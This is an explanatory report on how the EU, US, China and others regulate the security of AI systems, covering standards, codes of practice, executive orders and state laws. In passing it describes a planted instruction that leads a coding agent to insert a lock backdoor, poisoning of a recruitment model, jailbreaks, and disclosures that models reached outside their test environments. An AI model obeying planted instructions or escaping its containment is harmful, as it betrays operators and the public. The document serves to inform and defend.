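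Responding could mean halting the retraining and going back to last month's model. Resolving the problem would mean finding the false records, removing them and training again. This is probably the hardest step, because the records were designed to look genuine. The draft uses "control" to mean limiting, containing or managing the consequences of an attack over time. For example, the firm could cap the influence of any one client's records, so that the next dishonest agency gains less.

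If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the firm can use another measure, provided it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because, as the draft acknowledges, methods are changing and are not equally mature for every type of system. It also means inspectors will sometimes have to judge an engineering argument instead of checking whether a requirement has been met.

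### Testing and paperwork

Clause 11 has separate headings for testing resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality testing and attempts to exploit the model or algorithm. Another heading covers composite tests and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. To test for poisoning, the recruitment firm could plant false records in a copy of its data and see what the model learns. The clause also covers which points in a system's life trigger testing and how much to assume an attacker knows. That assumption can decide the result, because a tester with a copy of the model can often find attacks that someone who sees only its rankings would miss.

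Unlike ETSI's EN 304 223, the draft has a heading for acceptance criteria, and its scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. But the criteria share a single page with four other headings, so they can hardly include a detailed threshold for every attack. The provider will probably have to set many thresholds itself.

Clause 12 requires documentation of each earlier step, from the circumstances to the tests. It also covers the instructions for use, which the employer running the recruitment system needs in order to keep it secure. An inspector can use the records to trace a measure back to the threat it addresses, and then to the circumstances that made the threat relevant.

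### One heading for generative AI

The measures for the five targets in Article 15(5) fill about 11 pages, but threats to generative AI, including large language models, take up only a page at most. They share a single heading, which has no subclauses for the five kinds of measure.

The wording of the law partly explains this. The Commission drew up its original list of attacks in 2021, before ChatGPT. Legislators later added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks, but not prompt injection. The first sentence of Article 15(5) is broad enough to cover an applicant who hides instructions in a CV, because the applicant is an outsider trying to alter the system's output. It fits less well when an authorised user types the hostile instructions, since that person is arguably not an "unauthorised third party".

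The definitions in prEN 18282 address generative AI more fully than the contents list suggests. They cover direct and indirect prompt injection, and they classify the theft of a system's hidden instructions as a confidentiality attack. They also extend data poisoning to the documents that a system retrieves while running, which is a common way of giving a chatbot up-to-date information. However, definitions do not specify what a provider should do. Nannini and colleagues add that major surveys of attacks on AI agents came out too late for the drafters to use, at least in the working documents of January 2026.

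The draft also leaves out conventional cybersecurity, such as the protection of servers and ordinary software. A firm could carry out every measure in prEN 18282 and still lose its model through an unpatched server, so it would need other standards to cover conventional security.

### After the public enquiry

The draft went out for public enquiry in May 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 15 July as the closing date in Germany, and Lithuania's enquiry closed a day earlier. On 21 October, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, still listed the standard as under development. When the enquiry began, the CEN-CENELEC project entry gave 12 January 2027 as the publication date. For now, a provider that follows the draft gets no presumption of conformity.

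By that October, the Commission had cited only one harmonised standard for the AI Act. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286, on quality management for providers of high-risk systems. The standard can help the recruitment firm organise its work, but it does not replace a standard on poisoned data.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC have agreed to skip the final vote on the most delayed AI drafts if the enquiry vote is positive. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the cybersecurity draft takes this route, a complaint in the enquiry about its thin treatment of generative AI might not change the first edition. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards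 for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho also called on the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent.

### The separate duty on the largest models

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. A model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. It must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

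The main worry is that somebody could steal or leak a powerful model and use it to cause large-scale harm. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft. Article 15(5) focuses instead on attackers who change what a system does. If the recruitment firm builds its product on a large company's model, both articles can apply at once. Nannini and colleagues describe the model and the system built on it as two regulatory objects, and their providers may be different companies. The large company has to guard its model under Article 55, and the recruitment firm has to secure the finished system under Article 15.

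As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any harmonised standards on general-purpose models. It instead directs providers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Providers may use the Code to show that they comply.

### What signatories promise

The Code's main security promises are in Commitment 6 of its chapter on safety and security. Signatories must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers they intend to keep out. These must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects, given what its models can do now and are likely to do later. The Code doesn't specifically name foreign intelligence services, although Gekker and colleagues regard them as a main threat to frontier models. A signatory may have to include them under the last category, but the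 signatory itself makes the initial judgement.

The measures are more specific than most of those in EN 304 223. Signatories have to keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased model weights. They must encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security, and decrypt them only into temporary memory for legitimate use. Only people and software that need the weights may have access, and signatories must review that access at least every six months. The Code also suggests limiting how fast data can leave through an interface. Weights are very large files, so a slow connection gives the security team more time to notice a theft.

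To guard against insiders, signatories check training data for signs of tampering and run background checks on staff who could access the model weights. They also use sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company's systems. To test these measures, they commission outside security reviews where necessary, have red teams attack their defences, and give outsiders a secure way to report weaknesses.

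A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and it can phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable. Any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download is exempt, because a thief gains little from stealing it. As free models improve, more of the older closed models will become exempt.

Commitment 6 mainly protects the weights, so it does little about prompt injection. Another commitment requires safety measures that withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them, such as jailbreaks, in which a user prompts a model in a way that gets it to answer requests it would normally refuse.

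The Code also makes signatories decide who is responsible for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8 and divides the work into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must describe this division in its safety and security framework and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A head of security who sees that the model's weights need better protection should therefore have the means to provide it.

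By August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Article 55 still binds a company that does not sign, if its model is large enough, but the company must show in another way that its security is adequate.

### What the AI Office can enforce

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines under it for the first year. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now request documents, evaluate a model and demand changes. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers that put a model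 on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Under the Code, the Office can ask a signatory for specific evidence, such as the register of devices or the results of the latest access review. A company that hasn't signed has not made the Code's commitments, so the Office would have to argue that the company's protection falls short of "adequate". That may lead to a longer dispute about what counts as adequate.

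The 2026 amendments also give the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the underlying model's provider. If a large AI company sells recruitment software built on its own model, the Office will normally supervise both, but a national authority will supervise similar software that a start-up builds on a model it has bought. When a national authority asks the Office to act on a system that only the Office can supervise, the Office has four months to say whether it will.

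### A coding agent under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include connected devices and software. It exempts some products that have their own security rules, such as cars and medical devices. Makers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, choose secure default settings and supply security updates. The law also covers their processes for handling vulnerabilities. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027.

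Nannini and colleagues use a coding agent to show how the two laws apply. The agent receives a task, writes and tests code, and adds it to a company's software. Writing code is not on the Annex III list, so the agent is not normally high-risk, and Article 15(5) does not apply to it. The main AI Act duty they list for it is transparency. But if its code goes into a product with digital elements, the Cyber Resilience Act applies to that product.

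Say a company uses the agent to write software for its smart door locks. An attacker hides an instruction in a public code library, and the agent follows it by adding a secret way to open the locks. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the company is responsible for the locks' security whether an employee or the agent wrote the faulty code. So the company has good reason to restrict what the agent can do and to review its work, even though the AI Act does not require it to secure the agent.

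An agent sold as a program that customers install is also a product in its own right, so its developer has duties under the Cyber Resilience Act too. An agent that runs only as an independent cloud service generally falls outside that law, but its developer could still choose to use prEN 18282, which is open to systems that are not high-risk. Nannini and colleagues note that the standard lists open-ended code execution as a risk.

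The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act both apply in full when a high-risk AI system is also a product with digital elements, as recruitment software can be if employers install it on their own computers. To avoid duplicate work, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats a product that meets its requirements as also meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. This applies only to the extent that the maker's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. A declaration that covers passwords and updates but ignores poisoned training data would leave part of Article 15(5) unmet. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* (2026) records that a matching provision in the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the amending law, the change makes the link easier to see and leaves the relationship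 between the two laws unchanged.

The recruitment firm will therefore probably need standards written for both laws. For the Cyber Resilience Act, CEN-CENELEC (2026) lists planned standards on general principles, vulnerability handling and security requirements, and others for products such as browsers and password managers. The first of these came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. These standards can help the firm with the conventional security that prEN 18282 leaves out, and prEN 18282 covers attacks on data and models that a general software standard may miss.

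## How does the United States set AI security rules?

Congress has not passed a law like the EU's AI Act, so American companies have no general federal duty to protect their models against poisoning, prompt injection or theft. Instead, the federal government publishes voluntary guidance and makes agreements with the largest AI developers. California and New York have binding laws on frontier models, and members of Congress have drafted bills that would override such state laws.

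### NIST's guidance, from attacks to safeguards

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, defines the terms NIST uses in its other work on AI security. It gives each attack an identifying number, so other documents can refer to an attack, such as membership inference, without defining it again.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of results that a security programme should achieve. The Cyber AI Profile applies the framework to AI and is for people who plan an organisation's defences. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into three areas. "Secure" covers protecting the components of AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI for cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers resisting attacks that use AI. Only Secure deals with AI security in the narrow sense.

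The control overlays go into more detail. Each overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, to a particular technology or situation. Controls are safeguards such as limiting who can open a file. Federal agencies have to apply the catalogue to their own systems, and they often pass its requirements on to contractors. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) proposes overlays for five uses of AI: generative AI such as chatbots, predictive AI, single agents, several agents working together, and the development of AI itself.

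| NIST document | Use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2 | Naming attacks and known defences | Final; current edition from March 2025 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Setting priorities for a security programme | Preliminary draft from December 2025, with another draft to follow |
| SP 800-53 control overlays (IR 8605 series) | Choosing specific safeguards | Concept paper from August 2025 and partial outline from January 2026 |

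The overlays are behind schedule. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to release an overview and the predictive AI overlay for public comment by the fiscal quarter that ended on 30 June 2026. The project's web page still offered only the concept paper and the outline when NIST updated it on 20 October. The update was mainly a change of name, because a presidential order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

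NIST hopes to finish the series of overlays in 2027 if it has the resources. The overlay for agents is last in the planned order, which is unfortunate given the harm a hijacked agent can do.

The Profile is also moving slowly. NIST held a workshop on the draft in January 2026 and published a summary in August to inform the next draft. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for consistent terms and the stability of the Profile over time among the main themes. These aims could conflict if new kinds of attack keep requiring new terms.

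### How an overlay changes a control

Control AC-06 in SP 800-53, "least privilege", requires organisations to give users and programs acting for them only the access they need for their tasks. The requirement long predates chatbots. For example, a hospital applies it by letting a receptionist see appointments but not test results.

NIST's outline shows how to apply AC-06 to predictive AI. It keeps the wording of the requirement and explains that organisations should work out the minimum access for services, models and training pipelines (the automated steps that prepare data and train a model) as well as for people. NIST suggests giving the training pipeline, the live service and the monitoring tools separate identities, and limiting each account to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. The entry also cites the AI 100-2 numbers for data poisoning and model poisoning,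 so a security team can see which attacks the control is meant to hinder.

One of the outline's two examples is a system that screens CVs and learns from later interviews and hires. Under the adapted least-privilege control, the live service could read new CVs and run the current model, but it could not edit the training records. An attacker who took over the service would have no direct way to poison the next version of the model. A security team that saw least privilege only as a rule about employees' passwords might have missed this safeguard.

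The control would do little to stop a client with permission to submit hiring results from submitting false ones. To address that, the firm would need to check where its data comes from. NIST lists a provenance control among the candidates for the overlay, but the outline does not yet explain how to adapt it.

Other entries in the outline recommend details that SP 800-53 leaves to the organisation. For instance, SP 800-53 requires regular vulnerability scans but lets each organisation choose how often to run them. The outline recommends scanning when the system goes live, after any significant change to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk. Scanning after changes is useful because an updated model may have weaknesses that the old one lacked.

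At least one entry would be risky to copy into the generative AI overlay. It recommends checking incoming data for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This may work for a model that predicts when a pump will fail, because its input is sensor readings. A similar filter for a language model would miss many hostile instructions, because attackers can write them in ordinary prose.

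The overlays also assume that an organisation already has a working security programme and a "moderate" set of SP 800-53 controls. That is reasonable for a federal agency, but a start-up would have a lot to do before it could use the overlays.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Some of the cooperation it describes had already begun. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, examine their models before release, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported.

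The White House had shelved an earlier draft of the order in late May, and accounts of that draft conflict. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, it proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls it "nearly identical" to the order Trump signed.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and other agencies 60 days to set up a system for reviewing models. They had to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", which in practice means how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. They also had to set a threshold on those tests. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether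 a model is above the threshold and therefore a "covered frontier model".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model under development is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days. The company and the government can then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before attackers get a similar tool. Under the order, the 30 days come before the planned release to other trusted partners, not before public release as news reports usually say, so the government could see a model well before the public does.

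Another part of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with other agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse's job is to coordinate scans for software vulnerabilities, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which need fixing first. If three companies' models found the same flaw in a program that hospitals use, the clearinghouse could send the program's developers one confirmed report instead of three unverified ones, and help distribute the patch.

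The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. It also gives nobody rights enforceable against the government in court, so a company could not rely on it to sue over an unfair designation.

Most of this concerns what AI models could do to other people's computers, and only a small part concerns protecting the models themselves. Government access has to come with protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, because someone could also steal an unreleased model from a government laboratory that holds it.

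### A framework the public cannot read

On 3 August, a White House official told Axios that the framework had been "complete by the deadline" of 1 August (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, White House staff went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. But the White House does not plan to publish it, according to Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The order makes the benchmarks classified, but the framework itself is not classified (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

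Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed sources familiar with the discussions. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, only some employees may use a model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

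The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This leaves a large security gap. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can restrict the model or switch it off, but it cannot recall open weights that thousands of people have copied. An early review would therefore be more valuable for an open model.

The public may also learn less from CAISI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implement the order.

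### Six companies and a two-page accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement on frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks in it:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use.
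- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Companies should also make sure their models do not hack into other systems or gain access in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that models had reached outside their test environments.

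Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, so its agreement to outside audits is some progress. But the accord is much less specific than the Code, and none of its four layers deals directly with the theft of model weights. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so customers and the public depend on the company to release the findings.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves, although the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump was also considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools but did not name any members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

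### Arguments over voluntary rules

Speed is a good argument for voluntary arrangements. Federal agencies designed the review framework in 60 days, whereas the European standard for Article 15(5) is still a draft more than five years after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Officials can also change the threshold for covered models without waiting for Congress, and companies may be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they don't fear that the government will refuse them a licence. In the order's opening section, the administration also makes an economic argument, blaming "overly burdensome regulation" for stifling innovation.

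There are also good reasons to keep some of the tests secret. A published benchmark could show attackers which abilities the government considers most dangerous, and developers could train a model to do badly on it. Even Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank that is critical of the framework, accepts that some details should remain classified.

In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) objects to hiding everything else. Londoño argues that an evaluation is meant to provide a second opinion on a company's claims that its model is safe. If nobody outside knows the criteria, the evaluators or the results, the public has to take the government's word as well as the company's. People may also suspect that a company passed because of its political connections. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,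 and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025. The donation is not evidence of favourable treatment, but secrecy makes such suspicions hard to dispel.

Smaller developers object to the secrecy on commercial grounds. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warnings that the government may be deciding which companies get a head start. A start-up that has not seen the framework cannot tell whether its next model will be covered or how to prepare for a review.

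It is also unclear how voluntary the system is. In June, the government "effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market" by imposing export controls (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before they became available again. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model. Both companies may have wanted the help, but they also knew what had happened to Anthropic. Londoño fears that such a system could become as prescriptive as licensing. It could be worse in one respect, because a licensing law would normally include published criteria and a right of appeal.

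Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The secrecy looks easier to fix. The White House could publish its definitions, the list of participants and a summary of each review while keeping the test questions classified, and this would not slow it down much. Making the review compulsory would probably require an act of Congress.

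### What California and New York require

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) names New York and California as states regulating frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

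The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders, and how it takes national and international standards into account. This gives documents such as NIST's a modest place in binding law, though a company does not have to adopt any particular one. SB 53 does not set a minimum level of security, so a company may comply by promising little and doing what it promised. If it promises strict controls and neglects them, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Because the framework is published, customers and rivals can see how much each company has promised.

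Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Unauthorised access to model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and quietly studied it, the developer might have nothing to report under that heading. The law provides for a yearly review of its definitions.

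New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, so a large developer can probably use much of the same framework for both states. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, a much shorter deadline than SB 53's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

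### The dispute over state law

The White House wants a single national policy in place of separate state laws. The June order builds on a December 2025 order about overriding state AI laws, according to Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026). A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but the federal government can challenge one in court. The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. A ruling in that case on how far states may regulate AI could also affect state laws on AI security.

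Congress can override state law directly. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports. The draft would also extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That law protects companies from some legal claims when they share information about cyber threats.

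SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate model developers, so the draft would probably suspend much of both. Companies would have one set of rules to follow instead of several. The effect on security would depend on how closely the federal duties matched the state ones, especially on protecting model weights and reporting incidents. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

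By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger proposal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care is open-ended, so courts or regulators would have to decide what it requires of a company that stores model weights or sells an agent. The power to block a release would go well beyond the June order, which rules out using its voluntary framework to create a licensing system.

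## How do China, other countries and international bodies differ?

China requires many generative AI services to register before launch, and its national standard sets numerical pass marks for them. Most of these marks apply to tests of whether a chatbot produces forbidden content, and only a few clauses deal with attacks. Singapore relies on advice, while South Korea has a law with small fines. International bodies have mostly produced principles, so a company that passes a test in one country usually has to start again in the next.

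### China's regulator and its standards committee

China has no single AI law. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) describes a mixture of binding regulations and non-binding technical standards, including the Cybersecurity Law and interim measures on generative AI. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), supported by bodies such as the Ministry of Public Security. Providers must register a service before launch if the authorities consider that it can shape public opinion or mobilise society.

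National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, or TC260, manages the relevant standards in China. The main one is GB/T 45654, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued in April 2025. It took effect that November. As at ETSI, companies helped to write the requirements they would have to meet. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei's cloud business worked on the draft, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

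The "T" in GB/T marks a standard as recommended, so this standard is not binding by itself. But according to its introduction, it supports registration, testing and evaluation, and a provider that ignored it would have trouble showing the CAC that its service was ready. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures when its AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

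### From training data to registration

In China, a company building a chatbot for the public has to check a random sample of a website's content before collecting text from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use that site. It samples the text again after collection, then filters everything that will go into training.

The company also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including inciting subversion of state power, promoting violence, age discrimination and revealing trade secrets. It needs two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the chatbot should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The company has to update all three banks every month and its list of at least 10,000 forbidden or suspect keywords every week.

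| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
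| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything difficult. Its questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and the chatbot may refuse no more than 15 out of 300. The 5% limit on data sources and the 90% mark for answers are in the main text of the standard. The other marks are in an appendix of reference methods, so they are somewhat less firm.

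The company then sends its assessment to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews it before the national office decides. The procedure is simpler for a business that only connects its product to a model somebody else has already registered. The provider must reassess the model after an important update.

### Pass marks for content, paperwork for attacks

Several clauses of GB/T 45654 concern AI security. Providers must audit their development software for vulnerabilities and regularly inspect the model for backdoors. They must monitor inputs for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks, and keep the training environment separate from the live service.

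None of these duties has a pass mark. For backdoors, the assessor checks that the company has a method of finding and handling them and has kept records of doing so. The standard sets no minimum share of test backdoors that the company must find, and no limit on how many prompt injections may succeed. ETSI's EN 304 223 has no such thresholds either. China's standard does set numerical thresholds for language models, but they cover content, where an assessor can read an answer and decide whether it is acceptable. A threshold for attacks is harder to set because the result depends on how skilled the attacker is.

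The limits on training data offer little protection against poisoning either. If 1% of the code samples on a website contain a hidden backdoor, the site is still well below the 5% limit. The samples would probably not count towards the limit anyway, because they look like ordinary code rather than illegal or unhealthy content.

TC260's February 2024 forerunner to the 2025 standard, which had the same name, included a clause on assessing the security of the hardware and software supply chain. In its introduction to the 2024 document, CSET separates risks that many countries recognise, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, from rules specific to China's censored internet, such as how to answer questions about its political system. This division is also useful for the 2025 standard, because a foreign regulator might want to adopt its backdoor inspections but few would want its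 keyword list.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". GB/T 45654's own English title begins "Basic security requirements", but CSET changed "security" to "safety" because most of the text is about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate sabotage.

The choice of word matters when comparing countries. A reader who trusted the drafters' English title could conclude that China has a 90% pass mark for AI security that Europe lacks, but the 90% measures something else. Comparisons of laws and standards therefore have to be based on the clauses, and a count of documents with "security" in the title is of very little use if it includes Chinese ones.

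TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 and revised a year later, uses the same word in its Chinese title. The framework is voluntary and much broader than GB/T 45654. It separates risks in the technology itself from risks in its use, and matches them with countermeasures. The first group includes poisoned data and stolen or altered models, as well as bias and unexplainable decisions. A European company would probably assign these problems to different departments and check them against different standards.

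### Advice in Singapore, a statute in South Korea

Singapore mostly relies on voluntary frameworks and rules for particular sectors, according to Chee. Its Cyber Security Agency published *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024. They cover planning and design, development, deployment, operation and maintenance, and end of life, much as EN 304 223 does. The advice includes assessing risks before building, securing the supply chain, monitoring inputs and outputs, and disposing of data and models properly. A companion guide collects practical measures from industry and researchers. Neither document is legally binding.

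South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and be able to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Providers of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, energy and recruitment, need a risk management plan, human oversight and records. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), far below the EU's. The government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

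Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Korean Act does not list poisoning, adversarial inputs and other attacks. A hospital supplier in Seoul therefore has a legal duty to manage risk, but the statute gives it little help in deciding what to do about, say, a poisoned set of X-rays. Singapore's voluntary guidelines explain what to do, which makes them more useful to an engineer who already wants to secure the system, but the Korean Act gives the authorities some power over a company that doesn't.

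### Principles from the OECD and G7

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019. One principle is that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle. Technology ministers from the G7, seven large advanced economies, reaffirmed the principles in 2023, according to the *Global AI Law Policy Tracker*.

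Later that year the G7 produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. It is more specific about security than the OECD principles, with a recommendation that developers invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, including measures to secure model weights. The code is voluntary and sets no minimum level of protection. The OECD runs a scheme in which companies report how they apply the code, so outsiders can compare what the companies choose to disclose.

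### The UN dialogue in Geneva

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly approved a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an international scientific panel, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. One of its four themes was safe, secure and trustworthy AI, "including interoperability between governance approaches", according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. The 40-member scientific panel presented its first assessment at the dialogue.

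The written outcome of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance was a summary by its co-chairs, which records discussions and areas of agreement but imposes no duties. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the summary's recurring themes, including gaps between countries, the capacity to develop and govern AI, human rights and the protection of children. The list does not include attacks on AI systems, which is not surprising because many of the 163 countries that sent delegations have few AI developers of their own. The next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

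Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026), who co-led the session on safe and secure AI, wanted to go further. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, they called on the UN to develop a common safety baseline from existing documents, including the OECD principles, the Hiroshima code and the standards of ISO and NIST. They also want new systems to be tested independently against agreed thresholds before release. Using existing documents would save years of drafting, but most of them contain no thresholds, so governments would still have to negotiate these, which is the hardest part.

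### What the United States and China agreed

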